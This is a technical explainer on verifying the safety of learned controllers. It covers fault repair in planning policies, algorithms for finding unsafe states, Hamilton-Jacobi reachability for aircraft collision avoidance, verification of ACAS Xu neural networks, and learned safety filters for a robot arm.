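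Developers can use faults to repair a policy. In *Safety Debugging of Tree-Ensemble Action Policies in AI Planning*, Cascioli, Jain and colleagues do this for policies built from decision trees. Each tree scores every action, and the policy takes the action with the highest total. Their program changes the scores as little as it can while forcing a different action in each faulty state, then tests the new policy and repeats. In one truck-driving benchmark, the original policy was unsafe from every starting state they evaluated. After the program repaired 11,349 faults, the policy was unsafe from 1.2% of those states. Forbidding only the 11,349 faulty choices left it unsafe from 95.3%, so changing the scores also corrected decisions that the tests had not reached.

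The program produced repaired versions of 19 of the 21 listed policies, and six of these passed a full verification. The verifier ran out of time or memory on most of the others. The repaired policies usually reached the goal at least as often as the originals, but in one blocks-stacking problem the success rate fell from 92% of runs to 37% because the repaired policy got stuck in loops. Repair could not help in a problem about a truck on an icy one-way road, because no safe policy exists for it.

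### Three algorithms on one small graph

Finding faults depends on a program that can decide whether a given state is safe. Take a truck on icy roads, with five states:

| State | Actions and their possible outcomes |
|---|---|
| Depot (start) | *hill road* → Hilltop; *valley road* → Valley; *park* → Car park |
| Hilltop | *descend* → Valley or Crash |
| Valley | *climb* → Hilltop |
| Car park | *wait* → Car park |
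| Crash | forbidden |

Suppose the learned policy takes the hill road. The crash can only happen on the descent, but descending is not the fault, because a truck on the hilltop has no other way to go. The fault is the choice of the hill road at the depot, where the truck could still have parked. (Parking delivers nothing, but this test concerns only safety.)

Prop-U propagates the unsafe region backward. It keeps a list of unsafe states it has not yet processed and marks an action as dangerous as soon as one of the action's outcomes is unsafe.

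1. The list starts with Crash. *Descend* can lead there, so Prop-U marks it as dangerous. Hilltop has no other action, so Hilltop is unsafe and joins the list.
2. *Climb* and *hill road* both lead to Hilltop, so Prop-U marks both. Valley has no other action and joins the list. Depot still has two unmarked actions.
3. *Valley road* leads to Valley, so Prop-U marks that too. Depot still has *park*, the list is empty, and Prop-U stops.

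Crash, Hilltop and Valley are unsafe, and the other two states are safe. Prop-U has classified all five states, although the question was only about Depot.

Jain and colleagues introduced TarjanSafe, which searches forward from the state in question, following one action as deep as it can before trying the next. It recognises loops using Robert Tarjan's method for detecting groups of states that can all reach one another.

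1. From Depot it takes the hill road to Hilltop, then *descend*, and looks at Valley first. *Climb* leads back to Hilltop, which is already on the path. Going round a loop does no harm in itself, so TarjanSafe treats Valley as safe for the moment. It doesn't record this verdict, because the verdict depends on Hilltop, which is still undecided.
2. The other outcome of *descend* is Crash. TarjanSafe records Hilltop as unsafe.
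3. Back at Depot, it tries the valley road. It has no recorded verdict on Valley, so it explores Valley again, finds that *climb* leads to a state it now knows is unsafe, and records Valley as unsafe.
4. It tries *park*. Car park only leads back to itself, so TarjanSafe records it as safe, and then Depot.

Exploring Valley twice costs nothing here, but on larger graphs such repetition can be ruinous.

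iPI, short for improved policy iteration, is Schmalz and Jain's own algorithm. It starts with a candidate policy and tries to prove that policy safe, changing an action only when it turns out to be dangerous. In any one pass it explores each state at most once. Let the candidate take the first action listed in each state.

1. The first pass follows the hill road, finds Crash, and records Hilltop as unsafe. It switches Depot to the valley road. Since it has already visited Valley in this pass, it accepts Valley without looking again. This is a mistake, because Valley leads to Hilltop.
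2. The first pass met an unsafe state, so iPI runs a second. This time it follows the valley road, finds that *climb* leads to Hilltop, records Valley as unsafe, and switches Depot to *park*.
3. The third pass visits Depot and Car park and meets nothing unsafe. The candidate policy is now proved safe.

### Running times

Let *n* be the number of states, *m* the number of choices (a state together with one action possible there), and *b* the largest number of outcomes that any action has. Schmalz and Jain prove these running times, up to constant factors:

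| Algorithm | Best case, if a safe policy exists | Worst case |
|---|---|---|
| Prop-U | number of forbidden states | *b* × *m* |
| TarjanSafe | number of states in the smallest safe policy | exponential in *m* |
| iPI | number of states in the smallest safe policy | *b* × *m* × *n* |

Prop-U processes each unsafe state once, checking each transition into it once. The graph has at most *b* × *m* transitions, so the running time is linear in the size of the graph. Schmalz and Jain think it unlikely that any algorithm has a better worst case.

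For TarjanSafe, they construct a graph with *d* layers of two states each. Every state leads to both states of the next layer, and the last layer leads back to the start through one final state. The graph contains no danger at all. But everything in it belongs to one big loop, and TarjanSafe can only record a state as safe once it has finished the whole loop. Until then it explores a state again each time it arrives by a new route, and there are 2^*d* routes. With 20 layers the graph has 42 states and about a million routes. With 40 layers it has 82 states and about a trillion. (Schmalz and Jain give the bound as 2^*m*. Their graph has 2*d* + 2 choices, so strictly it shows growth of 2^(*m*/2 − 1), which is still exponential.)

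iPI avoids this by never exploring a state twice in one pass, at the price of sometimes needing another pass. The number of passes has a limit. If the candidate is unsafe, it can carry the agent from the starting state to a state already recorded as unsafe. Somewhere on the way it must step from a state with no such record to a state with one. A candidate takes a step like that only when every alternative is just as bad, so iPI can record one more state as unsafe. This can happen at most *n* times, and each pass costs at most *b* × *m*.

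Prop-U comes out ahead in the worst-case column, but the best-case column matters more here. The numbers of states and choices, *n* and *m*, both grow exponentially with the number of variables that describe a state. Even an algorithm that is linear in the size of the graph is impractical if it has to visit most of a graph that large. Prop-U does badly in the best case because it has to handle every forbidden state before it can answer anything.

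### Backward propagation runs out of memory

Schmalz and Jain tested their algorithms on scaled-up versions of the benchmarks from Jain and colleagues. These include stacking blocks, transporting packages, driving a truck along a line without passing the end, and control problems such as balancing an inverted pendulum. For each benchmark, they trained small neural networks with two hidden layers of 64 units as the policies to test. The largest instances had 80 integer variables with values up to 70. Each run had 12 GB of memory and 15 minutes.

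Prop-U failed before it propagated anything because there were too many forbidden states to store. A rule such as "the truck must not pass the end of the line" doesn't restrict where the packages are, so every arrangement of packages gives a separate forbidden state. A condition that fixes one of 80 variables and lets the other 79 take any value from 0 to 70 covers about 10¹⁴⁶ states, while 12 GB holds about 10¹⁰ at one byte per state. Jain and colleagues had already had the same problem with value iteration, which repeats the update rule for the unsafe region over every state. Value iteration almost always used up its 12 GB while it was still building the list of states.

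The obvious remedy is to store a description of the states instead of listing them. A binary decision diagram, or BDD, describes a set of states as a graph of yes-or-no tests. A state belongs to the set if following the branches that match its answers leads from the top of the graph to "yes". Every path tests variables in the same order. The diagram stores identical parts only once and omits any test whose answer makes no difference.

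Deleting the storage volume was fatal if there was no backup or if the backup was on that volume (¬K ∨ V). The diagram for this condition first tests whether a backup exists and, if it does, whether it is on the volume. In a world with 80 yes-or-no facts, these two tests describe about 9 × 10²³ fatal states, because the diagram does not test the other 78 facts.

BDDs are less compact when a condition relates many variables to one another. Suppose a BDD checks whether two 20-bit numbers are equal. If it tests the first bit of each number, then the second bit of each, and so on, it needs 60 decision nodes. If it tests all of the first number before any of the second, it needs more than a million, because it needs a separate path for each possible value of the first number.

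For their second attempt, Schmalz and Jain stored the forbidden set as a BDD and used regression to grow it into the unsafe region. In each round, they added the states where every available action might lead into the set found so far. The forbidden set itself fitted easily in memory, but the diagrams became too large after only a few rounds. This is likely because each backward step rewrites the condition in terms of everything that influences the next state, so variables that were independent at first soon depend on each other. The encoding is also large from the start. An integer between 0 and 70 takes seven bits, so 80 of them take 560, and describing an action takes a second copy for the state that follows.

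In the technical report, the two researchers don't give diagram sizes or say which variable orders they tried. Their results show that their implementation failed, but are weaker evidence that no BDD method could succeed. The evidence supports little more than their conclusion that propagating unsafe states seems fundamentally unsuitable for their own problems.

### Why searching forward needs so little

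On the same problems, iPI decided almost every state within a second. To prove a state safe, it only needs to find a set of states that includes the starting state and no forbidden ones, and an action for each state in the set whose outcomes all stay in the set. In the truck example, Depot and Car park are enough. The size of the unsafe region doesn't matter. In many of the benchmarks, an agent can stay safe by repeating a short loop, and both TarjanSafe and iPI find such loops quickly.

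Jain and colleagues also tested whether the agent can stay safe if it departs from its learned policy at most once in a run. Confirming bugs took longer under this restriction, even though it leaves fewer alternatives to explore, and the method missed many bugs. A safe loop that departs from the learned policy once per lap departs from it infinitely often, so the restriction rules out such loops, which are the easiest solutions to find.

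To prove a state *unsafe*, the program has to search differently, because it must show that every action can lead to a forbidden outcome. This search was also fast in these benchmarks because the forbidden outcomes were never many steps away.

iPI doesn't seem to need a good policy to start from. Schmalz and Jain ran it with three ways of choosing which action to try first: the order in the model file, the learned policy's preferences, and a random order. All three found safe policies quickly. The model's own order was the fastest, but only because sorting or shuffling the actions takes time. So the advantage came from following one candidate at a time through the states it can actually reach, and the candidate's quality mattered little.

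On the older benchmarks, TarjanSafe and iPI took about the same time. To separate them, Schmalz and Jain added a problem based on the game *Flappy Bird*. A bird moves up or down past fixed obstacles, and each move may or may not also carry it to the right. When it reaches the right-hand edge, it starts again on the left, so a safe bird flies forever in a long loop. There are many routes through this loop, much like the layered graph. For states where a safe policy exists, TarjanSafe's running time grew exponentially compared with iPI's. For unsafe states, the times did not differ significantly, because TarjanSafe can stop before it has tried all the routes.

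### How far the result carries

BDDs have worked well on closely related problems. In *Safety Verification of Additive Tree Ensemble Policies via Symbolic Search*, Schubert and Höller use them to search *forward* from the starting states, following only the actions that a decision-tree policy picks. With 4 GB of memory and 12 hours per run, their best configuration settled 27 of 30 benchmark policies, compared with 26 for an earlier method that groups similar states. In some block-stacking problems, the search ran for 166 steps without running out of memory.

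Their question was easier than Schmalz and Jain's because they only had to follow one fixed policy, not every policy an agent might switch to. But one of their comparisons isolates the effect of reachability. When they described the policy's choices over the entire state space in advance, they ran out of time or memory on several of the harder problems. The best configuration described the choices only for states the search had just reached.

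A backward search, by contrast, needs invariants, such as rules about which facts never hold together, to keep it out of impossible states like one where block A is on block B and block B is on block A. *An Empirical Study of the Effects of Spurious Transitions on Abstraction-based Heuristics* (2017) cites earlier work in which backward and forward BDD searches performed about equally well once they had enough of these rules. The BDD procedure that Schmalz and Jain describe doesn't include any, so this remedy hasn't been tested on their problems. Similarly, *FONDANT* (2026), a planner for actions with uncertain outcomes, works with sets of states and removes those the agent cannot reach. Its correctness proof shows that the resulting policy is just as good.

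Outside planning, backward propagation with BDDs has a much better record. One example is reactive synthesis, the automatic construction of controllers, often for circuits, that must stay safe whatever their environment does. *The 3rd Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2016)* (2016) reports that four of the six tools in the safety category used the classical backward method with BDDs. A solver of this kind was still competing in 2018, and two of its three configurations first worked with a coarser version of the problem and refined it as needed, according to *The 5th Reactive Synthesis Competition (SYNTCOMP 2018)* (2019).

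The IC3 algorithm combines the two directions, using forward and backward analyses to guide each other. *Property Directed Abstract Interpretation* (Rinetzky and Shoham, 2016) describes the algorithm and reports that its many variants have succeeded on both hardware and software. Cascioli and colleagues used a version of IC3 for three of their six safety proofs.

Forward search would not always do better either. iPI's worst case is also exponential in the number of variables, and the benchmarks suit it because their safe loops are short and their dangers are close by. If an agent looks after 40 machines, any of which can break down at any moment, then 2⁴⁰ (about a trillion) combinations of working and broken machines are possible whatever the agent does. A search that visits states one at a time would have to go through all of them. A BDD might describe the dangerous combinations in a few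 dozen tests, if the rule for which ones are dangerous is simple enough.

iPI evaluates a single state, while Prop-U, if it finishes, evaluates all of them, so a runtime monitor could then look up any result instantly. A second per decision is fine for testing a policy before release, and probably for an agent that books flights. For a controller that has to react within milliseconds, it may be worth running the whole backward computation in advance, if the state has few enough variables.

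## Aircraft collision avoidance

For a vehicle, the forbidden set can often be defined briefly in terms of distance, and the physics is well known. But position and speed vary continuously, so a checker can't go through the states one by one. A vehicle also takes time to respond to any action.

A car is driving toward a wall at 20 m/s, and its brakes can slow it by at most 5 m/s every second. Its stopping distance is the square of its speed divided by twice the deceleration, which is 400 / 10 = 40 m. The forbidden states are those in which the car touches the wall. At 20 m/s, every state less than 40 m from the wall is already in the unsafe region, because no choice of actions can prevent the crash. At 40 m/s, the unsafe region begins 160 m from the wall. A half-second delay before braking at 20 m/s adds 10 m to the stopping distance, for a total of 50 m.

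These distances depend on the assumed deceleration. If a wet road halves the deceleration, the car needs 80 m to stop. A checker that still used the dry-road figure would classify a car 60 m from the wall as safe, although the car could not stop in time.

### A safety value for every state

Few problems have a formula as simple as the one for braking. Control engineers have a general method called Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, after a type of differential equation. It starts with a margin function *h*(*s*), which measures the distance to failure. The margin is positive outside the forbidden set, zero on its edge and negative inside it. The method then computes a safety value *V*(*s*), the smallest margin that will ever occur from state *s* onward if the agent acts as well as possible. When time advances in steps, the value satisfies this equation, as given in *Latent Safety Filtering for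 Humanoid Locomotion Using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2026):

*V*(*s*) = min { *h*(*s*), max over actions *a* of *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*)) }

Here *f*(*s*, *a*) is the state that follows when the agent takes action *a* in state *s*. The worst margin from now on is the smaller of the present margin and the worst margin still to come.

For the car, the margin is the gap to the wall and the best action is to brake fully. The table shows two cars that both start at 20 m/s. A negative gap is how far past the wall's surface the car would have travelled if the wall had not been there.

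| Seconds of braking | Speed (m/s) | Gap if the car starts 50 m away | Gap if the car starts 30 m away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| 1 | 15 | 32.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 12.5 | −7.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

The computation runs from the bottom row to the top. In the last column, the stopped car has a value of −10. One second earlier, the value is the smaller of −7.5 and −10, which is −10, and it stays −10 back to the first row. So the car that starts 30 m away has a margin of 30 and a value of −10. The car that starts 50 m away has a value of 10.

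A negative value means that the margin will become negative at some point even if the agent takes the best available actions, so the agent will enter the forbidden set. A positive value means that some way of acting keeps the margin positive forever. The states with negative values make up the unsafe region, and states with a value of exactly zero lie on its boundary. The agent can also use the values to decide how to act, by choosing the action that leads to the state with the highest value.

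This is the same backward computation that marked unsafe states with a 1 in the storage example, but with distances instead of ones and zeros. Higher numbers now mean safer states, so the minimum and maximum swap. The term *h*(*s*) has the same purpose as adding the forbidden condition again at every step of a plan. Without it, a car that drove through a thin wall and stopped on the far side would count as safe.

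The equation has more than one solution. For instance, if no margin is below −1,000, setting *V* to −1,000 everywhere also satisfies it. A program finds the right solution by starting with *V* = *h* and applying the equation repeatedly, which lowers the values until they stop changing. This is awkward for programs that learn *V* by trial and error, since their early estimates can be too high or too low. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a remedy introduced by Fisac and colleagues, which mixes some of the present margin into each update so that only one solution remains. That paper's version also averages over random outcomes, so a positive value no longer rules out a crash. An action with a 1% chance of a value of −10 and a 99% chance of 5, for example, averages 4.85.

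### Two aircraft as a game

Mitchell, Bayen and Tomlin (2005), in *A Time-Dependent Hamilton–Jacobi Formulation of Reachable Sets for Continuous Dynamic Games*, treated a meeting of two aircraft as a game in which one evades and the other pursues. Real pilots don't try to collide, but an aircraft that can escape a pursuer doing its worst can also escape any other pilot flying within the same limits. The equation needs a second choice, *d*, for the pursuer:

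*V*(*s*) = min { *h*(*s*), max over *a* of ( min over *d* of *V*(*f*(*s*, *a*, *d*)) ) }

The margin *h* is now the distance between the aircraft minus the separation that air traffic control requires, which is five nautical miles. The pursuer chooses after seeing what the evader is doing at that moment, an advantage that *Synthesis and Deployment of Maximal Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2026) also gives to the disturbance in its version of the game. Mitchell and colleagues gave the pursuer this advantage on purpose, because it can make the unsafe region too large but never too small. (Control engineers usually call this region the backward reachable set, even though it leaves out states from which the evader can still escape.)

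The unsafe region extends many miles in front of an aircraft and hardly at all behind it, because the aircraft always moves forward. Mitchell and colleagues tested their program on a case in which both vehicles have the same speed and turning limits, for which game theory gives exact points on the boundary. They solved the equation on a grid of states. The largest error was about the width of one grid cell, and the average error was less than 3% of that width. The error can be smaller than a cell because the value changes continuously, so the program can estimate where it crosses zero between two grid points. But the errors can go in either direction, so the program may classify an unsafe state close to the boundary as safe, even if the world model is exactly right.

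Another test used about 1,600 examples from the centre that controls high-altitude traffic over northern California and Nevada. For each pair of aircraft, the program took speeds and turning limits from flight data and looked up whether either aircraft was in the other's unsafe region. It caught every potential conflict and raised three false alarms. In one conflict, a flight from Philadelphia to San Francisco was on course to come too close to one from Anchorage to Los Angeles, and the controller resolved it by telling the first to descend. The game does not model altitude, so its evader could not have descended. Leaving out a means of escape makes the check more cautious, which may be acceptable for an alarm but would be a serious limitation in a system that chooses the manoeuvre.

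### What a grid costs

Each aircraft in this game has two position coordinates and a heading, so a pair has six variables. A grid with 100 points per variable would have a trillion (100⁶) cells. At four bytes per cell, one copy of the value function would take 4 terabytes. But a collision depends only on where the aircraft are relative to each other. Mitchell and colleagues therefore fixed the evader at the origin and described the pursuer by its relative position and heading. This leaves three variables, which need only a million cells, or 4 megabytes.

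A third aircraft adds three more relative variables and brings the grid back to a trillion cells. In 2005, Mitchell and colleagues could solve problems with up to three variables interactively, while four or five were slow but feasible. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) reviews ways around this limit. If the physics splits into parts that interact only through a few shared variables, a program can solve the parts separately and combine the results. This method gave exact sets for a drone model with ten variables. Where no exact split exists, the program can shrink the problem by treating some variables as though an opponent controlled them, but this enlarges the unsafe region. For three vehicles, researchers proved safety by solving the game for each pair and adding a program that decides which vehicle avoids which.

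Another option is to avoid using a grid. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Perturbed Continuous-Time Linear Systems Using Set Propagation* presents a method that carries whole geometric shapes backward in time. On a pursuit game with four variables, its results were similar to those of a grid solver. Going from 15 to 35 grid points per variable increased the grid from about 51,000 cells to 1.5 million. A grid must also cover the whole unsafe region, so the user needs a rough idea of the answer before starting. The shape-based method avoids both problems, but it only works for linear systems, and turning aircraft are not linear in general.

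### Collision tables and the networks that replace them

ACAS X is a family of systems that warn an aircraft about others nearby and tell it how to avoid them. *Guaranteeing Safety for Neural Network-Based Aircraft Collision Avoidance Systems* (Julian and Kochenderfer, 2019) describes two members. ACAS Xa is for large crewed aircraft, tells pilots to climb or descend, and has become an international standard. ACAS Xu is for uncrewed aircraft and tells their remote pilots to turn. Its five outputs, called advisories, are weak left, weak right, strong left, strong right and "clear of conflict", meaning no turn is needed.

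The designers computed the advice in advance with a program that works backward through a grid of possible encounters and scores every advisory in each one. The score resembles the safety value, but it is an average over likely behaviour and includes penalties for unnecessary alerts and for reversing earlier advice. A good score therefore doesn't rule out a collision.

The resulting tables are too large for the memory of certified aircraft computers, so researchers trained neural networks to reproduce the scores. Early networks for ACAS Xu used about a thousandth of the memory. Because parts of ACAS X were not public, Julian and Kochenderfer built two open systems modelled on it. VerticalCAS advises climbs and descents, and HorizontalCAS advises turns. The VerticalCAS table has 36.4 million states and takes 1.22 GB, while its networks take 103 KB. Part of that reduction comes from leaving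 out the other aircraft's vertical speed. The VerticalCAS networks give the same advisory as the table 94.9% of the time, and the HorizontalCAS networks 97.9%. Any evidence that the tables are safe does not cover the cases where the advisories differ.

Earlier work had checked single outputs, for example that the network advises a strong right turn when another aircraft approaches from the left. Such checks can catch obvious mistakes, but a network that passes them all can still steer into a collision over a minute. Every turn changes the network's next input, so a proof of safety has to include the aircraft's motion.

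### A proof by forward search

Julian and Kochenderfer searched forward. They divided the possible encounters into small cells and used a verification program to find every advisory the network could give in each cell. From each cell, they then computed all the cells the aircraft could occupy one second later. They repeated this until the set of reachable cells stopped changing or included a near mid-air collision, with the aircraft within 500 ft horizontally and 100 ft vertically. The reachable set is an over-approximation, so if it contains no near mid-air collision, the real system can't reach one if the aircraft move within the assumed limits.

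Both systems passed. For VerticalCAS, with the other aircraft in level flight, the proof held when the pilot's acceleration differed by up to 5 ft/s² from the expected figure, which is 12.2 ft/s² for an ordinary climb or descent. At a difference of 5 ft/s², the guaranteed vertical separation when the aircraft first met horizontally was 101 ft, just outside the limit. At a difference of 6 ft/s², it was 12 ft and the proof failed. This doesn't show that a collision would happen, because the over-approximation may have caused the failure.

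HorizontalCAS guaranteed 1,046 ft of separation, but only if both aircraft followed the assumed motion exactly. The proof failed when turn rates could differ slightly from those assumed. Julian and Kochenderfer retrained the networks with a lower penalty for alerts. The proof then held for differences of up to 0.2 degrees per second, but the retrained system alerts the pilot more often.

### Searching backward from a near collision

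Bak and Tran (2022), in *Neural Network Compression of ACAS Xu Early Prototype is Unsafe*, searched backward through 45 networks that compress an early version of the ACAS Xu table. They assumed perfect sensors, instant compliance with every advisory, constant speeds, and another aircraft that flies straight. They also rounded the networks' inputs, at first to the nearest 500 ft of position, 100 ft/s of speed and 1.5 degrees of heading. Rounding leaves only finitely many possible inputs, so the checker can run the network on each one without analysing its internal structure.

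The search works as follows:

1. Divide all the near collisions into boxes, each with a small range of positions, headings and speeds. For each box, consider all five advisories that the aircraft could have been following.
2. Run the physics back by one second. At a fixed turn rate this is a linear calculation, so the set of earlier states is exact.
3. Run the network on every rounded state in that set, and keep only the states where it gives the advisory that step 2 assumed.
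4. Repeat from the states that remain. If none remain, no encounter ends in this box. If the aircraft are now more than 60,760 ft apart, beyond the system's range, the search has found a complete encounter that starts normally and ends in a near collision.

The first attempt used 1,267,200 boxes and usually took less than a minute to find an encounter in which the aircraft came too close. A counterexample for the rounded system might be harmless in the original, so Bak and Tran replayed the encounters without rounding and found that the aircraft still came too close.

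In one of these encounters, the aircraft using the system is flying at 114 ft/s and has already cleared the path of another flying at 1,100 ft/s. The network outputs an instruction to turn, which takes the slower aircraft back into the other's path. About a minute after the start, they are 254 ft apart. Without the system, there would have been no near collision. Designers often evaluate these systems by comparing the number of near collisions with and without them over many simulations, and a system can do well on that measure while causing some collisions.

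In another encounter, which lasts 159 seconds, the other aircraft passes directly behind and its bearing jumps from −180 to +180 degrees. Both values represent the same direction, but they are very different inputs to a neural network. The advisory switches from weak left to strong right at that moment, and Bak and Tran think the jump probably caused the near collision.

Random simulation finds few of these cases. For aircraft at the same altitude, Bak and Tran averaged 17 near collisions per 1.5 million simulated encounters. When the aircraft started at different altitudes, the average fell to 0.07, or about one near collision in 21 million encounters. In 150 million simulations with different starting altitudes, the own aircraft never flew faster than 343 ft/s in a near collision, but the backward search found a near collision at 964 ft/s.

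Most of the failures involved a slow aircraft and a fast intruder, so Bak and Tran limited the system's own aircraft to speeds of 1,000 to 1,200 ft/s. They proved the rounded system safe in that range in 32 minutes, after checking 3.7 million boxes. But the system is meant to work from 100 ft/s upward, and 1,000 ft/s is about 590 knots, faster than an airliner normally cruises. The proof also doesn't cover the original networks, which don't round their inputs. A manufacturer could make the proof apply by building the rounding into the aircraft's software, but the advice would be slightly less precise.

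Another gap between the model and real flight is that the proof checks for near collisions only once per second. Two aircraft flying head-on at 1,200 ft/s each close 2,400 ft in one second, so they could pass through the 1,000-ft-wide danger zone between two checks. Bak and Tran say that known techniques could extend the analysis to the moments in between.

For a comparison with the forward search, both speeds were fixed at the values that Julian and Kochenderfer had used. The backward search proved the rounded system safe in 61 seconds on a machine with 128 virtual processors, or about two processor-hours at most. The forward analysis of HorizontalCAS took 227 processor-hours, even though its networks were smaller, but its proof applies to networks without rounding. Backward search is well suited to this problem because the danger zone is tiny compared with the system's range and a few numbers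 describe the whole encounter. By contrast, the planning benchmarks on which backward search failed had up to 80 variables, most of which were not constrained by the forbidden conditions.

### What an under-approximation can establish

Running a network on every rounded input is practical only if the network has few inputs. In *BURNS*, Sidrane and Tumova (2024) instead translate the network and the vehicle's motion into an optimisation problem, and compute an under-approximation of the set of states from which the vehicle reaches a target set. They sample states from which a simulated vehicle reaches the target. For each one, a solver looks for the nearest state from which the vehicle might miss, and every state closer than that is certain to reach the target. These closer states, combined across all the samples, form the under-approximation. The solver's simplified model of the motion allows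 every real outcome and some unreal ones, so if every outcome it allows ends in the target, the real outcome does too.

Their target is a goal that the vehicle should reach. If every possible starting state is inside the under-approximation, the controller is certain to reach the goal. If some are outside, nothing follows. Sidrane and Tumova tested this on a simulated robot moving in two dimensions, going back seven steps:

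| Samples per step | Share of the true set covered | Computing time |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 59% | 3.1 minutes |
| 15 | 88% | 8.5 minutes |
| 25 | 94% | 13.2 minutes |

Using 15 or 25 samples, the method proved that the robot reaches the goal from one starting area. It failed to prove this with 5 samples because they covered too little of the set, not because the robot behaved differently.

If collisions were the target, the method could find bugs but not prove a controller safe, because even 94% coverage would miss 6% of the states that lead to a crash. A safety proof needs an over-approximation, which Rober and colleagues had already computed for the same robot problem. The method also slows down sharply as steps are added. The seventh step took more than half of the total time, even though the network had only three layers of ten neurons.

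### Sensors, pilots and the other aircraft

Bak and Tran make idealised assumptions, such as perfect sensors and instant compliance. These make their counterexamples more convincing, because sensor errors and delayed responses can't explain the failures. However, their proof is weaker evidence of safety in a real flight, which might violate any of the assumptions. Julian and Kochenderfer relaxed several assumptions one at a time to see when their own proofs would fail.

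When Julian and Kochenderfer let the pilot of the VerticalCAS aircraft follow any advisory from the previous three seconds, near collisions became reachable. *A Reachability Method for Verifying Dynamical Systems with Deep Neural Network Controllers* (2019) explains how this happens. The system advises an aircraft slightly below another one to descend, but the pilot is still climbing and ends up above it. The system then advises the pilot to climb, just as the pilot starts to follow the earlier advice to descend. They fixed this by preventing the system from reversing its advice more than once, and the proof then held with the delay included.

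Julian and Kochenderfer could not prove HorizontalCAS safe when they allowed for sensor error. They let the measured position be wrong by up to 5% of the distance, which at a range of 10,000 ft is 500 ft, equal to the radius of the danger zone. The analysis took about a hundred times longer. In many cells the network might advise either a strong left or a strong right turn, so it could keep alternating until the aircraft met. They suggest penalising or limiting reversals here too, but did not report a proof with that change.

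The proofs also make stronger assumptions about the other aircraft than the designs do. Julian and Kochenderfer let the intruder turn by up to 1 degree per second when they computed the HorizontalCAS table. In the proof for the retrained networks, it could turn by only 0.2 degrees per second, a rate at which a full circle takes half an hour. A proof has to cover every manoeuvre its assumptions allow, whereas a table based on averages can give unlikely ones little weight. Julian and Kochenderfer could not verify safety when the intruder was as fast as the system's own aircraft. They note that their method can't give a guarantee against an intruder with equal or greater ability to manoeuvre, because such an intruder could chase the other aircraft into a collision.

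The game formulation allows for an intruder that tries to cause a collision, and computes the states from which it would succeed. The computation still needs limits on the intruder's speed and turn rate. If a real aircraft turns faster than the assumed limit, the true unsafe region may be larger than the computed one, and the alarm may come too late.

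## Robots and language-model agents with learned models of the world

Aircraft designers can write down how an aircraft turns and how much separation it needs, but nobody has comparable formulas for a robot arm lifting an open bag of sweets. The bag bends, the sweets slide where the cameras can't see them, and a spill can't be defined simply as a distance between two objects. But people can recognise a spill in a photograph, so a program can learn the forbidden set from images they have labelled. It can learn the world model from recordings of what happened when the arm moved.

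In *Generalizing Safety Beyond Collision-Avoidance via Latent-Space Reachability Analysis*, Nakamura, Peters and Bajcsy (2025) used this approach to build a safety filter, a runtime monitor that also replaces each action it blocks with a safe one. They tested it on a real robot arm with a bag of Skittles open at one end. If the arm grips the closed end and pulls up sharply, the sweets fall out. The spill becomes unavoidable before any sweets land on the table, so the filter has to recognise spilled sweets and also find the rest of the unsafe region, the earlier states from which a spill can no longer be prevented.

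### From recordings to a safety filter

The method has five steps.

1. *Record the arm.* The team made 1,300 recordings with two cameras. The arm moved at random in 1,000 of them. In another 150 a person used it to pick up the bag without spilling, and in the last 150 the person spilled some.
2. *Learn a world model.* One neural network, the encoder, turns each set of camera images into a list of numbers called the latent state. A second network predicts the next latent state from the recent ones and the arm's action.
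3. *Learn the forbidden set.* The lead author marked the first frame in each recording where sweets had spilled, which took about two and a half hours in total. A third network, the failure classifier, learned from these labels to give a positive number to safe latent states and a negative number to failures. This number replaces the hand-written margin.
4. *Approximate the safety value.* The latent state is far too large for a grid. In the team's simulated car experiment it had 544 numbers, so a grid with ten points for each would have 10⁵⁴⁴ cells. The team used reinforcement learning (trial and error) instead, with all the trials taking place inside the world model. Each trial in the car experiment started from a real recorded image and ran for only 25 steps, because longer predictions drift away from anything in the data. This step produces the safety value and a fallback policy, which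 picks the action with the highest value.
5. *Filter the actions.* When a person or a policy proposes an action, the world model predicts the next latent state. If its safety value is above a threshold, the arm carries out the action. Otherwise the fallback policy takes over. In theory the threshold could be zero, but the team set it to 0.3 on the real arm to allow for errors.

These steps don't depend on who or what controls the arm. The team used the same filter with a human operator and with two different learned policies.

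### Why the equation needs a discount

The safety equation used for aircraft has many solutions, so a program that learns by trial and error can get stuck on a wrong one. Suppose the arm can hold the bag still forever, with a margin of 1. If the program's first guess is −5, each update takes the smaller of 1 and −5, which is −5 again, so the filter permanently treats a harmless state as one where failure is unavoidable.

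Nakamura and colleagues therefore use the remedy from Fisac and colleagues, a discounted version of the equation that mixes in some of the present margin. Here *h*(*z*) is the margin of latent state *z*, and *z′* is the state that the world model predicts after action *a*:

*V*(*z*) = (1 − γ) *h*(*z*) + γ min { *h*(*z*), max over actions *a* of *V*(*z′*) }

If the world model gives several possible next states, the equation uses their average value. The discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.9, the first update for the arm holding the bag gives 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × (−5) = −4.4. The next gives −3.86, and later updates keep rising toward 1, the correct value. Each update is a contraction, meaning it multiplies the largest error by γ or less. The equation therefore has exactly one solution, and repeated updates approach it from any starting guess.

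The discount also makes distant failures count for less. Suppose the margin is 1 now, but in *n* steps it will unavoidably fall to −1 and stay there. The correct value is −1, but the discounted equation gives 1 − 2γⁿ, which is positive when γⁿ is below one half. With γ = 0.9, the filter would miss an unavoidable failure seven steps away. With γ = 0.9999, the figure Nakamura and colleagues used, it would miss only failures more than 6,900 steps away, or nearly eight minutes at the arm's 15 steps per second. But with a factor that close to 1, training corrects bad guesses very slowly. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) started with a factor of 0.85 and raised it to 0.9999 during training.

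### A simulated car, a stack of blocks and a bag of sweets

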